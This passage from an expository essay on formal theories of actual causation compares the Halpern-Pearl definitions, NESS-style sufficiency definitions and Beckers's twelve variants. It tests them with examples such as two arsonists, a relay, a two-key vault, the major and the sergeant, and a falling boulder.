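Halpern and Pearl made this change because of an example from Mark Hopkins and Pearl. A prisoner dies if B fires a gun that A has loaded, or if C loads and fires another gun. A loads the first gun but B never fires it, and C kills the prisoner. Under the original definition, A's loading the gun is a cause of the death, because the death depends on it if we suppose that B shoots and C does not. The new condition (b) also requires that, with A's gun loaded, the prisoner still die if we change only C's action. A's action fails this condition because nobody shoots in that case, and the prisoner lives.

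Halpern's modified definition allows the witness only its actual values, here written w*. To meet AC2, there must be a set W and values x′ such that:

[X ← x′, W ← w*] Y ≠ y

This definition needs no condition (b), because if we leave X at its actual value and set the witness to the values it already has, nothing changes. Suzy's throw passes the test with BH as the witness, as in the last row of the table for the bottle.

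### The verdicts on the fire

The first match is a cause under the original definition, with M2 set to 0 as the witness. The forest then burns if the first match falls and survives if it does not, which satisfies both (a) and (b). The updated definition also requires the forest to burn when the first match falls and M2 stays at 1, which it does. Each match is therefore a cause under both definitions. The pair also meets AC2, but it fails AC3 because each match meets AC2 on its own.

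Under the modified definition, we may hold M2 fixed only at 1, and then the forest burns whatever the first arsonist does. Neither match is a cause by itself, but the pair is. It meets AC2 because there is no fire if we set both variables to 0, and it meets AC3 because neither match meets AC2 alone.

Now suppose the forest burns only if both matches fall, so that F = M1 ∧ M2. The fire then depends on each match, and the three definitions agree.

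| Definition | Either match is enough | Both matches are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Original and updated | Each match is a cause, but the pair is not | Each match is a cause, but the pair is not |
| Modified | The pair is a cause, but neither match is | Each match is a cause, but the pair is not |

Halpern sees something attractive in both rows. It is natural to call each match a cause, but only the modified definition distinguishes the two fires. Surprisingly, it counts the pair as a cause when one match would have been enough, but not when the fire needed both. This is because a cause, under the modified definition, is a smallest set of events that we would have to change to prevent the effect, given the witness. When either match alone would burn the forest, we have to remove both to prevent the fire.

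Saying that the fire depends on the pair is also slightly misleading. "If the pair had not occurred" could mean that just one match fell, and the forest would still have burned. Saving the forest requires removing both matches, which makes even the weaker claim that at least one match fell false. Halpern and Pearl therefore note that a purely counterfactual theory would count the disjunction "the first match fell or the second did" as a cause. They do not allow disjunctions as causes, though they say they have no strong intuition about this.

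### Parts of causes

Halpern calls each event in a cause "part of a cause", and observes that what we ordinarily call a cause is often only part of one under the modified definition. According to Beckers, Halpern later suggested treating "cause" and "part of a cause" as synonyms when using that definition, which would make each match a cause. The suggestion is fairly safe because Halpern proves that every part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under the original and updated ones.

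The converse is false, which leads to a good objection. Suppose the second arsonist always copies the first, so that M2 = M1. If the first match did not fall, the second would not fall either, so the fire depends on the first match by itself. That makes the first match a cause, and AC3 then rules out any larger set containing it as a cause. The fire does not depend on the second match, whether or not we hold the first fixed. So the second match is not even part of a cause, although it burns the same trees as before.

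Beckers takes the objection from Rosenberg and Glymour, who describe a gang that obeys its leader's order to join him in shooting someone. Any one of the shots would have killed the victim. Under the modified definition, only the leader's action is a cause of the death. Rosenberg and Glymour call this "a morally intolerable result" and report that Halpern accepts it. The original and updated definitions count every gang member's action as a cause. But the objection does not need a moral premise, because whether the second arsonist was copying someone seems irrelevant to whether the match helped to burn the forest.

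Halpern also shows how to turn parts of causes into causes by adding variables. Let A be 1 if only the first match burns the forest, B if only the second does, and C if both do:

A = M1 ∧ ¬M2

B = ¬M1 ∧ M2

C = M1 ∧ M2

F = A ∨ B ∨ C

In the actual case, only C is 1. If we hold B at 0 and remove the first match, there is no fire, so the first match is now a cause by itself under the modified definition. So is the second, with A as the witness. But if we add only B and write F = M1 ∨ B, the first match is a cause and the second is not even part of one. Halpern defends these results by arguing that the variables in a model show what we care about.

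That defence works if the new variables describe something more than which matches fell, such as the mechanism or intensity of the fire. If B merely means "the second match fell and the first did not", then we cannot hold B at 0 while removing only the first match, because the second match would still have fallen. Jäger's requirement that every combination of values be possible therefore excludes the model.

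### The proof for a single variable

The definitions disagree about the two matches, but they all satisfy the dependence principle. Halpern proves this with an empty witness. Suppose X is a single variable, X = x and Y = y both occurred, and [X ← x′] Y ≠ y. We need to show that X = x meets all three conditions.

AC1 is true by supposition. With an empty witness, condition (a) of AC2 and the single condition in the modified definition both become [X ← x′] Y ≠ y, which is also true by supposition.

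Condition (b) of the original definition concerns interventions that set X, and perhaps other variables, to their actual values. The actual values still solve all the equations after such an intervention, and a model without loops has only one solution in each context, so Y is still y. The updated definition also considers subsets of the witness, but the only subset of an empty witness is itself.

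A single variable X is always minimal, as AC3 requires, because the only smaller set is the empty set, which never meets AC2. To meet it in the original or updated definition, the intervention W ← w would have to make Y differ from y, by condition (a), and also leave Y equal to y, by condition (b). In the modified definition, W ← w* changes nothing, so Y cannot differ from y.

This proof depends on our being free to leave the witness empty. A definition that removes this freedom can violate the principle by accident, as Halpern shows with a definition that Hitchcock proposed in 2001. Halpern's case is abstract, but we can adapt it to the fire. Suppose a leader orders both arsonists to drop their matches, and they obey. Let L be 1 if the leader gives the order:

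M1 = L

M2 = L

F = M1 ∨ M2

Without the order there would have been no fire. But Hitchcock's definition tests one path from cause to effect at a time, holding the variables off that path at their actual values. When we test the path through the first match, we must hold M2 at 1, and the forest burns with or without the order. The same happens on the path through the second match. Under this definition, therefore, the order is not a cause, even though the fire depends on it. Hitchcock also considers a version in which variables off the path may take other values, and this version does count the order as a cause. The violation counts against the stricter definition, because the leader's order plainly did cause the fire.

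Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, propose a definition that handles two independent matches well, since it lets us set M2 to 0 when testing M1. But it has a similar problem with the leader. It requires every variable on some path from cause to effect to be a cause of the effect, with the same witness. It also excludes from the witness any variable that changes when we change the candidate cause. The order affects both matches, so the witness must be empty. Neither match then counts as a cause of the fire, so the order doesn't either.

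### Why sets are different

The corresponding principle for sets would be that X = x causes Y = y if Y = y depends on X = x, where X may contain several variables. This principle would allow irrelevant events to be part of a cause. Suppose there is only one arsonist, who sneezes while dropping the match. If we remove both the match and the sneeze, there is no fire, so the fire depends on the pair, and by this principle the pair caused it. The same would be true if we replaced the sneeze with any other event in the forest. Halpern and Pearl included AC3 to exclude such irrelevant additions, so all three of their definitions violate the principle for sets.

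Restricting the principle to minimal cases, in which the effect depends on the set but not on any smaller set within it, does not fully repair it. The restriction excludes the sneeze and keeps the two matches, but it still covers Suzy and Billy's throws. The shattering depends on neither throw alone, but the bottle would have survived if neither child had thrown. The restricted principle would therefore count the two throws together as a cause, and so Billy's throw as part of a cause, although his rock never touched the bottle. The modified definition avoids this result because Suzy's throw meets AC2 by itself when BH is the witness, so the pair fails AC3. Joint dependence is not enough for joint causation, because the throws and the matches show the same pattern of dependence, yet both matches contributed to the fire and only one throw contributed to the shattering.

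Some definitions could not satisfy a principle for sets, because they allow only single events as causes. Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz, and independently Hopkins, proved that the original Halpern-Pearl definition is one of these, at least in models with finitely many variables. Beckers proves the same for all his definitions that test whether an event is necessary by removing it from a sufficient set instead of changing its value. Lee and Bareinboim define only single causes and leave sets for future work.

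Halpern and Pearl thought that causes were always single events under the updated definition too, but Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, found a counterexample. Two people, A and B, vote for a candidate, and two scanners record B's vote. The candidate wins if A votes for her or if both scanners read 1. However, A has access to the scanners and would have set them to 0 if A had not voted for her. With C1 and C2 as the scanner readings, the equations are:

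C1 = A ∧ B

C2 = A ∧ B

WIN = A ∨ (C1 ∧ C2)

If we set A to 0, the candidate wins when we set both scanners to 1 and loses when we set both to 0, so the two readings together are a cause of her win. To show that C1 = 1 was a cause by itself, we would again have to set A to 0. But if we then leave the second scanner alone, it reads 0 and she loses even when the first scanner reads 1, which violates the updated condition (b).

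The example works because A's vote affects both scanners. Halpern proves that a set of several events cannot be a cause under the updated definition if no variable outside the set affects its members. No such variable affects the two independent matches, so they cannot together be a cause under that definition.

### The major and the sergeant

Even for a single variable, the principle doesn't specify which alternative to the actual event to consider. As with the train, any one value x′ that prevents the effect is enough for dependence. In an example that Jonathan Schaffer credits to Bas van Fraassen, a major and a sergeant both shout "Charge!" at a corporal, who charges. The corporal obeys the major if the major gives an order, and otherwise obeys the sergeant.

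Following Beckers, let M and S stand for what the major and the sergeant do, with 1 for "Charge!", 0 for "Halt!" and −1 for silence. C stands for what the corporal does. The equation is C = M unless M = −1, in which case C = S. In fact M = S = 1, so C = 1.

| Intervention | C |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| M ← 0 | 0 |
| M ← −1 | 1 |
| S ← 0 | 1 |
| S ← −1 | 1 |

The corporal would not have charged if the major had ordered a halt, but would have charged on the sergeant's order if the major had kept silent. Because a halt would have prevented the charge, the principle implies that the major's order was a cause. If the principle required every alternative to prevent the charge, it would imply nothing about the major's order. The Halpern-Pearl definitions also require only some alternative x′, so the proof above works whichever alternative prevents the effect. The proof would not work for a definition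 that fixes the alternative in advance, such as one that always uses the default.

The principle does not settle whether the sergeant's order was also a cause. Most philosophers think it was not, because the major's order overrode it. The original and updated definitions count it as a cause, because the charge depends on it if we suppose that the major is silent. Halpern and Pearl do not fully share the majority's intuition, and think the answer depends on how the corporal decides. If the corporal ignores the sergeant whenever the major speaks, we can add a variable for the sergeant's effective order, and then the sergeant's shout is no longer a cause. But the corporal might check that the orders do not conflict and then attend only to the sergeant, perhaps because the sergeant's dialect is clearer. In that case, they say, it would make sense to call the sergeant the cause.

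Under the modified definition, the sergeant's order is not even part of a cause. The charge depends on the major's order alone, so AC3 excludes any larger set that contains the major's order. It is odd that this result relies on "Halt!" being one of the major's options, since nobody gave that order. If the major could only order a charge or stay silent, the charge would depend on both orders together but on neither alone, like the fire, and the sergeant's order would be part of a cause.

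Under the original and updated definitions, whether an event is a cause can also depend on options that nobody took. In one of Halpern's examples, one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river and another dumps 60. Suppose it takes 80 kilograms to kill the fish. The deaths depend on the first company's dumping, and under the modified definition the second company's dumping is not a cause. Under the two older definitions, it is a cause if the first company could have dumped 50 kilograms, because that amount would have killed the fish only with the second company's 60 added. It is not a cause if the first company's only options were to dump 100 kilograms or none.

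Contrastive theories of causation make the alternatives part of the causal claim. Gallow, in *A Model-Invariant Theory of Singular Causation*, treats causation as a relation between a cause, an effect and an alternative to each. Halpern and Pearl extend their definition to claims such as "Susan's running rather than walking to music class caused her fall". On one reading, her running was a cause and she would not have fallen if she had walked. (They note another reading, on which walking would also have made her fall, but she did not walk.) On the first reading, the major's ordering a charge rather than a halt caused the corporal to charge, but his ordering a charge rather than staying silent did not.

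A contrastive theorist still has to explain the ordinary claim that the major's order caused the charge. Gallow counts such a claim as true if the contrastive claim is true for some choice of alternatives. This has the same form as the dependence principle, which also requires only one suitable alternative. Another option is to let the conversation determine the alternative. On this view, the ordinary claim is false if we are discussing what would have happened had the major kept quiet, even though the charge depends on the major's order when the alternative is an order to halt. Someone who takes this view must reject the principle as stated, but can accept a contrastive version of it. They can also agree with the principle's defenders about what would have happened after any order.

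The contrastive version also explains a seemingly paradoxical consequence of the original principle. Suppose the major had said nothing, and the corporal had charged on the sergeant's order. An order to halt would have prevented the charge, so by the original principle the major's silence caused it. The major therefore causes the charge whether they order it or say nothing. The contrastive version states the alternative, which is the same in both cases. The corporal charged because the major did what they did rather than order a halt.

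## A relay and a two-key lock: definitions built from sufficient sets

The Halpern-Pearl definitions test whether there is a way to prevent the effect by changing the candidate cause. An older approach starts from sets of events that guarantee the effect, and counts an event as a cause if one of these sets would not guarantee the effect without it. Suppose a short circuit burns down a house that contains flammable material and has no sprinklers. The short circuit could not have destroyed the house by itself, but together with the other conditions it guaranteed the fire. Those conditions would not have guaranteed the fire without the short circuit. The philosopher J. L. Mackie gave an analysis of this kind in 1965. The legal scholar Richard Wright later named his own version "NESS", in which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set.

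"Necessary" here means that a particular set would not be sufficient without the condition, though the effect might have occurred without that set. When two arsonists each drop a match and either match would burn the forest, each match by itself forms a set that guarantees the fire. Both matches are therefore causes, although the fire depends on neither. The test appeals in tort law partly because the but-for test would excuse both arsonists.

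*AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for tracing harm in systems of autonomous agents, proves that the NESS test and Halpern's modified definition agree about which events belong to a cause in certain "monotone" models, where adding an event can never prevent the outcome. In these models, a cause under the modified definition is a smallest set containing at least one event from every minimal sufficient set, because preventing the outcome means disrupting all of them. This explains the modified definition's surprising verdicts on the two fires. If either match is enough, the minimal sufficient sets are {M1} and {M2}, so a cause must contain both matches. If the fire needs both, the only minimal sufficient set is {M1, M2}, so each match is a cause by itself. The agreement can fail when one event controls another. When the second arsonist copies the first, the second match still guarantees the fire by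 itself, but it is not part of any cause under the modified definition.

*Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) describes the NESS idea as the philosophy underlying definitions of actual cause. Beckers thinks most of those definitions depart from it. Pearl started from it in 2000, arguing that causal models could make it precise where ordinary logic could not, but he soon turned to more complicated notions. The original and updated Halpern-Pearl definitions let the witness take values it did not actually have, so the supposedly sufficient set may include events that never happened. Beckers returned to the idea and formalised it directly. (He formalised Wright's version separately, in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*.) He considers three kinds of sufficiency, requires each either in every context or only in the actual one, and combines each of the six resulting conditions with two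 kinds of necessity, which gives twelve definitions.

### Three kinds of sufficiency

Beckers's simplest example is a chain of three variables, which we can picture as a switch that closes a relay, which lights a lamp. Let X be 1 if the switch is on, A be 1 if the relay is closed, and Y be 1 if the lamp is lit:

X = U

A = X

Y = A

In the actual context U = 1, so all three variables are 1.

A set of events is weakly sufficient for an effect if the effect occurs when we fix the variables in those events at the values the events specify and let the equations determine all other variables. X = 1 is weakly sufficient for Y = 1, because turning on the switch closes the relay and lights the lamp.

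A set is directly sufficient if it produces the effect whatever values we give all the other variables. A = 1 is directly sufficient for Y = 1, but X = 1 is not, because we could turn on the switch but hold the relay open. When variables have two values, we can read the directly sufficient sets off the effect's equation. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) describes how the statisticians Tyler VanderWeele and James Robins write such an equation as a list of alternative combinations of conditions, each a distinct sufficient cause. For example, the equation F = M1 ∨ M2 lists two sufficient causes of the fire.

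Strong sufficiency allows for intermediate steps. A set is strongly sufficient for an effect if it fixes the value of every variable in some network that includes the effect, whatever values we give to the other variables. X = 1 is strongly sufficient for Y = 1 along the network {A, Y}. Beckers proves that strong sufficiency is equivalent to a chain of direct sufficiency. Here, X = 1 is directly sufficient for A = 1, which is directly sufficient for Y = 1.

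Direct sufficiency implies strong sufficiency, which implies weak sufficiency. The bottle example shows how weak and strong sufficiency differ. Billy's throw is weakly sufficient for the shattering in all contexts, because if he throws, his rock hits the bottle whenever Suzy's does not. His throw is not strongly sufficient in all contexts, because there is no fixed route from it to the shattering. His rock hits the bottle only if Suzy doesn't throw, so his throw does not guarantee any single value of BH, as a network would require.

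We can also require sufficiency only in the actual context. Every set of actual events is then weakly sufficient for everything else that happened, because setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing. When an arsonist sneezes while dropping a match, even the sneeze is sufficient for the fire in this sense. A definition that uses weak sufficiency in this way must rely on its necessity condition to exclude such events.

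### Two kinds of necessity

Each of the twelve definitions keeps the Halpern-Pearl requirements that the candidate cause and the effect actually occurred and that the cause is minimal. Each also requires a witness W, whose variables keep their actual values w*, such that X = x and W = w* are together sufficient for Y = y. The candidate cause must then be necessary to this set in one of two senses:

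- Contrastive necessity: for some other value x′, the set X = x′ and W = w* is not sufficient for Y = y.
- Minimal necessity: W = w* is not sufficient for Y = y by itself.

The contrastive test replaces the candidate cause with an alternative, and the minimal test deletes it from the set. For strong sufficiency, the altered set must be insufficient along the original network and every smaller network within it that contains the effect. Otherwise the altered set might produce the same effect in fewer steps, and the candidate cause would not have been necessary.

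The two tests often agree. If the forest burns only when both matches fall, and the arsonists act independently, then the two matches together are sufficient for the fire in every context. The first match is necessary under both tests, because the set stops being sufficient whether we change M1 to 0 or delete M1 and keep only M2 = 1.

Definition 1 combines weak sufficiency in the actual context with contrastive necessity. Its sufficiency condition is automatically satisfied, so the only substantial requirement is that Y differ from y when we set X to x′ and hold the witness at its actual values. This is Halpern's modified definition. Beckers concludes that the modified definition formalises the NESS idea, even though sufficiency does not appear in it. The original and updated definitions are not equivalent to any of the twelve.

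If we use minimal necessity instead, we get Definition 7, which nothing can satisfy. It requires that the witness by itself not be sufficient for the effect in the actual context. But setting the witness to its actual values changes nothing, so the effect still occurs.

### The relay

Definition 3 uses direct sufficiency in the actual context and contrastive necessity. It is equivalent to a condition in Pearl's first definition of actual causation, from 1998, so it is not an artificial target.

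If someone had turned the switch off, the relay would have opened and the lamp would have gone out. The lamp's being lit therefore depends on the switch, and by the dependence principle the switch's being on is a cause. To check whether Definition 3 agrees, we need a witness, and the only candidates are the empty set and {A}:

- With an empty witness, X = 1 is not directly sufficient for Y = 1, because the lamp goes out if we set A to 0.
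- With A as the witness, X = 1 and A = 1 are directly sufficient. But so are X = 0 and A = 1, because a closed relay lights the lamp whatever the switch is doing. X = 1 is therefore not necessary.

Under Definition 3, then, the switch caused the relay to close and the closed relay caused the lamp to light, but the switch did not cause the lamp to light. Beckers proves that under this definition only a parent of the effect can be a cause, where a parent is a variable that makes a difference through the effect's own equation.

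This makes the verdict depend on how much detail a model includes. The switch counts as a cause if we leave out the relay and write Y = X, but it stops counting as one when we add the relay, even though the circuit is the same. The same problem arises with Suzy's throw. It counts as a cause of the bottle shattering if the model goes straight from the throws to the bottle, but not if the model has a variable for her rock hitting it. We could nearly always add another step between a cause and its effect, so a sufficiently detailed model would have hardly any causes under Definition 3.

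The violation therefore counts against Definition 3 as a general definition of causation. Definition 3 is still a reasonable definition of a direct cause relative to a model, and Beckers still uses it as a shortcut. When no path from X to Y has intermediate steps, Definitions 2, 3 and 8 all give the same result for X. Definition 2 handles the relay correctly by replacing direct sufficiency with strong sufficiency. Turning on the switch fixes the values of both A and Y, while turning it off does not guarantee Y = 1 along any network, so the switch being on is a cause.

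### The two-key lock

Definition 10 fails in a different way. It uses weak sufficiency in all contexts and minimal necessity. Beckers's counterexample is again abstract, but it fits a bank vault with a lock that opens only if two people turn their keys. The manager decides whether to open the vault, and the deputy always copies the manager. Let A be 1 if the manager turns a key, X be 1 if the deputy does, and Y be 1 if the lock opens:

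A = U

X = A

Y = X ∧ A

In fact the manager turns a key, so all three variables are 1.

| Intervention | A | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X ← 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| X ← 1 and A ← 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A ← 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As the second row shows, the lock would have stayed closed if the deputy had not turned the second key. The opening depends on the deputy's action, which is therefore a cause by the dependence principle.

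Definition 10 gives the opposite answer. The deputy's key is not weakly sufficient by itself in all contexts, because the lock stays closed if the manager does nothing. The witness must therefore include A = 1, which is sufficient together with X = 1. But A = 1 is also sufficient without X = 1, because whenever the manager turns a key, the deputy turns the other one. The deputy's action is therefore not necessary to the set, and no other witness is available.

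An event can still happen after we delete it from a set. When we remove X = 1, the equation X = A still sets X to 1, so the deputy's key turns even though the test is meant to check whether the manager's key can open the lock without it. Contrastive necessity avoids this problem by setting X to 0, which overrides the equation. The lock does not open when X = 0 and A = 1, so Definition 4, which differs from Definition 10 only in using contrastive necessity, correctly counts the deputy's action as a cause.

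Minimal necessity doesn't cause this problem when combined with direct or strong sufficiency, because both require the effect to occur whatever values we give to variables outside the set. If we delete X = 1 from the set, X becomes one of those variables, so we must also consider X = 0. The manager's key is not directly sufficient by itself, because we can keep the deputy's key from turning. Definition 7 has a more extreme form of Definition 10's fault, since in the actual context the equations restore every event we delete.

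Definition 10 resembles the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, which counts only the leader of the obedient gang as a cause of the victim's death. A defender of that verdict could point out that the death did not depend on any follower's shot. That defense is not available for Definition 10, because the deputy's key was indispensable.

### All twelve definitions

The table gives each definition's verdict on the switch, on the deputy's key, and on the dependence principle.

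| Definition | Sufficiency | Contexts | Necessity | Is the switch a cause? | Is the deputy's key a cause? | Satisfies the principle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weak | Actual | Contrastive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Strong | Actual | Contrastive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Direct | Actual | Contrastive | No | Yes | No |
| 4 | Weak | All | Contrastive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Strong | All | Contrastive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
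| 6 | Direct | All | Contrastive | No | Yes | No |
| 7 | Weak | Actual | Minimal | No | No | No |
| 8 | Strong | Actual | Minimal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 9 | Direct | Actual | Minimal | No | Yes | No |
| 10 | Weak | All | Minimal | Yes | No | No |
| 11 | Strong | All | Minimal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 12 | Direct | All | Minimal | No | Yes | No |

Beckers lists only Definitions 3 and 10 as violating the principle because he has already discarded Definition 7 and merged the equivalent definitions. Definitions 3, 6, 9 and 12 are equivalent to one another, 2 is equivalent to 5, and 8 is equivalent to 11.

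These equivalences have two sources. With direct sufficiency, it makes no difference whether we delete the candidate cause X or replace its value. If we delete X, the remaining set is sufficient only if the effect occurs for every value of X, so the set fails exactly when some value x′ makes it fail. With direct or strong sufficiency, it also makes no difference whether we consider all contexts or just the actual one, provided outside variables enter the model in a certain way. The proof for the definitions that pass relies on the same condition.

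### Why six definitions pass

Suppose that X = x and Y = y both occurred, and that setting X to x′ would have prevented Y = y. We need to show that X = x is a cause under Definitions 1, 2, 4, 5, 8 and 11. A single variable is automatically minimal, as with the Halpern-Pearl definitions.

Definitions 1, 2 and 8 involve only the actual context, and an argument slightly simpler than Beckers's covers them. We leave the witness empty and, for the definitions that need a network, use the one containing every variable except X. Setting X to its actual value leaves every other variable at its actual value, so X = x is sufficient for Y = y. Setting X to x′ prevents Y = y, so X = x′ is not even weakly sufficient. This makes X = x contrastively necessary, as Definitions 1 and 2 require. Under Definition 8, we delete X = x instead. The remaining empty set is not sufficient, because X is outside the network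 and Y = y would have to hold for every value of X, including x′.

Definitions 4, 5 and 11 are more demanding, because the effect must follow in every context. Beckers assumes that an outside variable U appears only in equations of the form V = U, which just copy its value. A variable V with such an equation is a root variable, and A is the only one in the vault. Once we set all the root variables, the context no longer affects anything.

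We can therefore use all the root variables except X, at their actual values, as the witness. Together with X = x, they reproduce the actual events in every context, so they are sufficient for Y = y, both weakly and along the network of all remaining variables. If we replace x with x′ in the actual context, the other root variables already have their witness values, so the result is the same as if we had changed X alone, and Y = y does not occur. This is enough for Definitions 4 and 5. For Definition 11, we delete X = x, and since X is outside the network, we again have to consider x′.

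The argument fails for Definition 10 at this last step. The definition has no network and does not vary the values of other variables, so nothing forces X to take the value x′. In the vault, the witness is A = 1, and the rest follows from the deputy's equation. For Definition 3, the argument fails earlier, because fixing the root variables does not fix the effect if we may also interfere with the steps in between.

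Without the assumption about outside variables, Definitions 4, 5 and 11 can violate the dependence principle. Suppose a fire needs a match and oxygen, and a modeller writes F = M ∧ U, leaving oxygen outside the model. In a context with oxygen, the fire depends on the match. But the match does not guarantee a fire in every context, and the witness cannot contain U, because only variables with equations can belong to it. All three definitions therefore deny that the match caused the fire. Beckers fixes this by giving oxygen its own variable, with the equations O = U and F = M ∧ O. The witness can then include O = 1, and the match is a cause again. We can convert any model this way, so the assumption is harmless in practice, but someone who applies these definitions to an unconverted model may find violations of the principle that come from the notation.

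The journal published a one-page notice, Beckers's *Correction to: Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, in August 2021. The verdicts in the table each follow from the definitions by the arguments just given, so none of them rests on the paper's authority.

### Billy's throw and the railway switch

A definition that counted every event as a cause of every other would satisfy the dependence principle, and two of the definitions that satisfy it do count too many events as causes.

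Definition 4 counts Billy's throw as a cause of the bottle shattering, even though Suzy's rock broke the bottle and his arrived too late. His throw is weakly sufficient for the shattering in every context. It is also contrastively necessary, because in a context where Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle survives if he doesn't throw either. Definition 4 requires only that the effect follow in each context, by whatever route, so it doesn't distinguish his throw from Suzy's. Preemption is the standard test for theories of causation, so Beckers regards this failure as disqualifying.

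Definition 8 goes wrong with the train whose two possible tracks rejoin before its destination. Let F be 1 if an engineer flips the railway switch, sending the train down the right-hand track, and 0 if she leaves it alone, sending the train down the left-hand track. T is the track as before, with 2 for a breakdown, and R is 1 if the train reaches the point where the tracks rejoin:

T = F

R = 1 if T ≠ 2, and R = 0 otherwise

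She flips the switch and the train arrives. Under Definition 8, flipping the switch caused the arrival, although the train would have arrived anyway and most people think the flip did not cause it. F = 1 guarantees T = 1 and hence R = 1, so it is strongly sufficient along the network {T, R}. If we delete F = 1, we are left with the empty set, which is not strongly sufficient. It does not fix T, because F might be 0 or 1, and if we leave T outside the network, we have to consider a breakdown. If she had left the switch alone, that would have been a cause of the arrival by the same reasoning.

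Contrastive necessity gives the right answer here. F = 1 was not necessary for the arrival, because F = 0 is also strongly sufficient for it, by way of the left-hand track. Deleting an event, however, does not compare it with a specific alternative. Under Definition 8, any event that is strongly sufficient for an effect is a cause of it, because deleting the event leaves only the empty set, which is never strongly sufficient.

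The April rain example shows the same fault. Beckers counts a set as sufficient for "a fire in May or June" if it is sufficient for a May fire or sufficient for a June fire. With electrical storms in both months, rain guarantees a June fire and no rain guarantees a May fire. The contrastive test therefore implies the rain did not cause the forest to burn. But if we delete the rain from the set, the storms alone guarantee neither a May fire nor a June fire, so Definition 8 makes the rain a cause of the forest burning.

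This leaves Definition 1, Halpern's modified definition, and Definition 2, which Beckers recommends. Both satisfy the dependence principle, so it can't be used to choose between them. Beckers instead compares their results in cases where the effect need not depend on the candidate cause.

In a case from Halpern, five people on a ranch vote on whether to go on a round-up. If the first two agree, the group does what they want. If the other four all vote against the first, the first person's vote decides. Otherwise the majority wins. The first two vote to go and the other three vote to stay, so the group goes. Under Definition 1, all five votes are parts of causes, including the three votes to stay. For example, if the second voter had voted to stay and the third had voted to go, the group would have stayed by majority. Neither change alone would have made a difference, so the two votes together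 are a cause. Definition 2 counts only the first two votes. Halpern agrees that this is the intuitive answer, but would reach it by adding variables to the model.

Definition 2 is also more consistent about the prisoner, who dies if B fires the gun that A loaded or if C fires another gun. Suppose that A loads the gun and that B and C both fire. Under Definition 2, A's loading the gun is a cause regardless of how B and C came to act. Under Definition 1, if parts of causes count as causes, A's action is a cause when B and C act independently or when C copies B, but not when B copies C. Now suppose that B does not fire, and that C fires because B does not. A's loading the gun is then part of a cause under Definition 1, although nobody fired that gun. Under Definition 2, A's action is never a cause when B does not fire.

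Unlike the other definitions discussed in this section, except Definition 8 and its equivalent, Definition 2 can count an event as a cause even if no intervention on other variables would make the effect depend on it. Beckers gives an abstract example and finds both answers plausible, but a railway version makes Definition 2's answer harder to accept. Suppose the left-hand track divides in two, with a second switch deciding which branch a train takes, and all three routes rejoin before the destination. The engineer again sends the train to the right. Given that the train is running, flipping her switch guarantees the right-hand route and hence the arrival. Leaving it alone does not guarantee any particular route, because the route would then depend on the second switch. Under Definition 2, flipping her switch therefore caused the train to arrive. Yet it made no more difference than it did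 when the left-hand track was undivided, and it is hard to see why a fork on a track the train never used should matter. In *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers has since proposed the definition based on simplified models, and that definition also satisfies the principle.

### Could a defender of Definition 10 reject the principle?

A violation shows only that a definition and the principle cannot both be right. Someone attracted to Definition 10 could keep it and call the vault a counterexample to the principle. Once the manager had turned a key, the lock was bound to open. On this view, the deputy's action was merely one of the ways the manager's action took effect, and we should not count it separately.

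However, Definition 10 does not treat other intermediate events in this way. In the relay, the switch guarantees that the lamp lights, and the relay's closing is merely how the switch takes effect. Yet Definition 10 counts the closed relay as a cause, because A = 1 is weakly sufficient for Y = 1 and the empty set is not. The deputy's key differs because it works only together with the manager's key, which also controls the deputy. It is hard to see why an event that works only in combination with another should stop counting as a cause when the other event also brought it about.

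The verdict is also unstable. If the deputy decides independently whether to turn a key, Definition 10 counts the deputy's action as a cause, although the keys and the lock work as before. The same happens if the deputy copies the manager except when asleep. Let R be 1 if the deputy is awake, with its value set from outside, and change the deputy's equation to X = A ∧ R. Suppose the deputy is in fact awake, so everything happens as before. The manager's key is still no longer sufficient in all contexts, because in some the deputy is asleep and doesn't turn the other key. The deputy's action therefore becomes a cause under Definition 10. A defender of the definition would have to say that whether a deputy who was awake helped to open the vault depends on whether the deputy could have been asleep.

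Like Definition 4, Definition 10 counts Billy's throw as a cause of the shattering, even though his rock never touched the bottle. His throw is weakly sufficient in all contexts, and the empty set is not, because in some contexts nobody throws. Yet Definition 10 excludes a key that turned in the lock. Given both verdicts, its defender can't say that it captures a stricter notion of causation for which dependence is too weak a test. People who doubt the dependence principle because they think a cause must be physically connected to its effect would reject both, so their doubts don't support Definition 10.

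## The boulder and the hiker: dependence combined with transitivity

A boulder comes loose and rolls towards a hiker, who sees it and ducks. The boulder passes just over his head, and he survives. The example comes from an early draft of Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation*. It is a problem for any theory that combines the dependence principle with transitivity, as Lewis's 1973 theory does. Transitivity is the claim that if one event causes a second and the second causes a third, then the first causes the third.

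Let B be 1 if the boulder falls, D be 1 if the hiker ducks, and S be 1 if he survives. The context sets B to 1, and the other equations are:

D = B

S = ¬B ∨ D

He ducks if the boulder falls, and he survives if it doesn't fall or he ducks.

| Intervention | B | D | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B ← 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D ← 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The argument has three steps:

1. If the boulder had not fallen, the hiker would not have ducked. By the dependence principle, the boulder's fall caused him to duck.
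2. If he had not ducked, he would have died. By the dependence principle, his ducking caused him to survive.
3. By transitivity, the boulder's fall caused him to survive.

The conclusion seems absurd, because the boulder was the only thing that put the hiker in danger. The dependence principle doesn't imply it without transitivity, since the second row of the table shows that he would have survived if the boulder had stayed put. But this lack of dependence doesn't refute the conclusion, because Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter even though it would have shattered without her throw.

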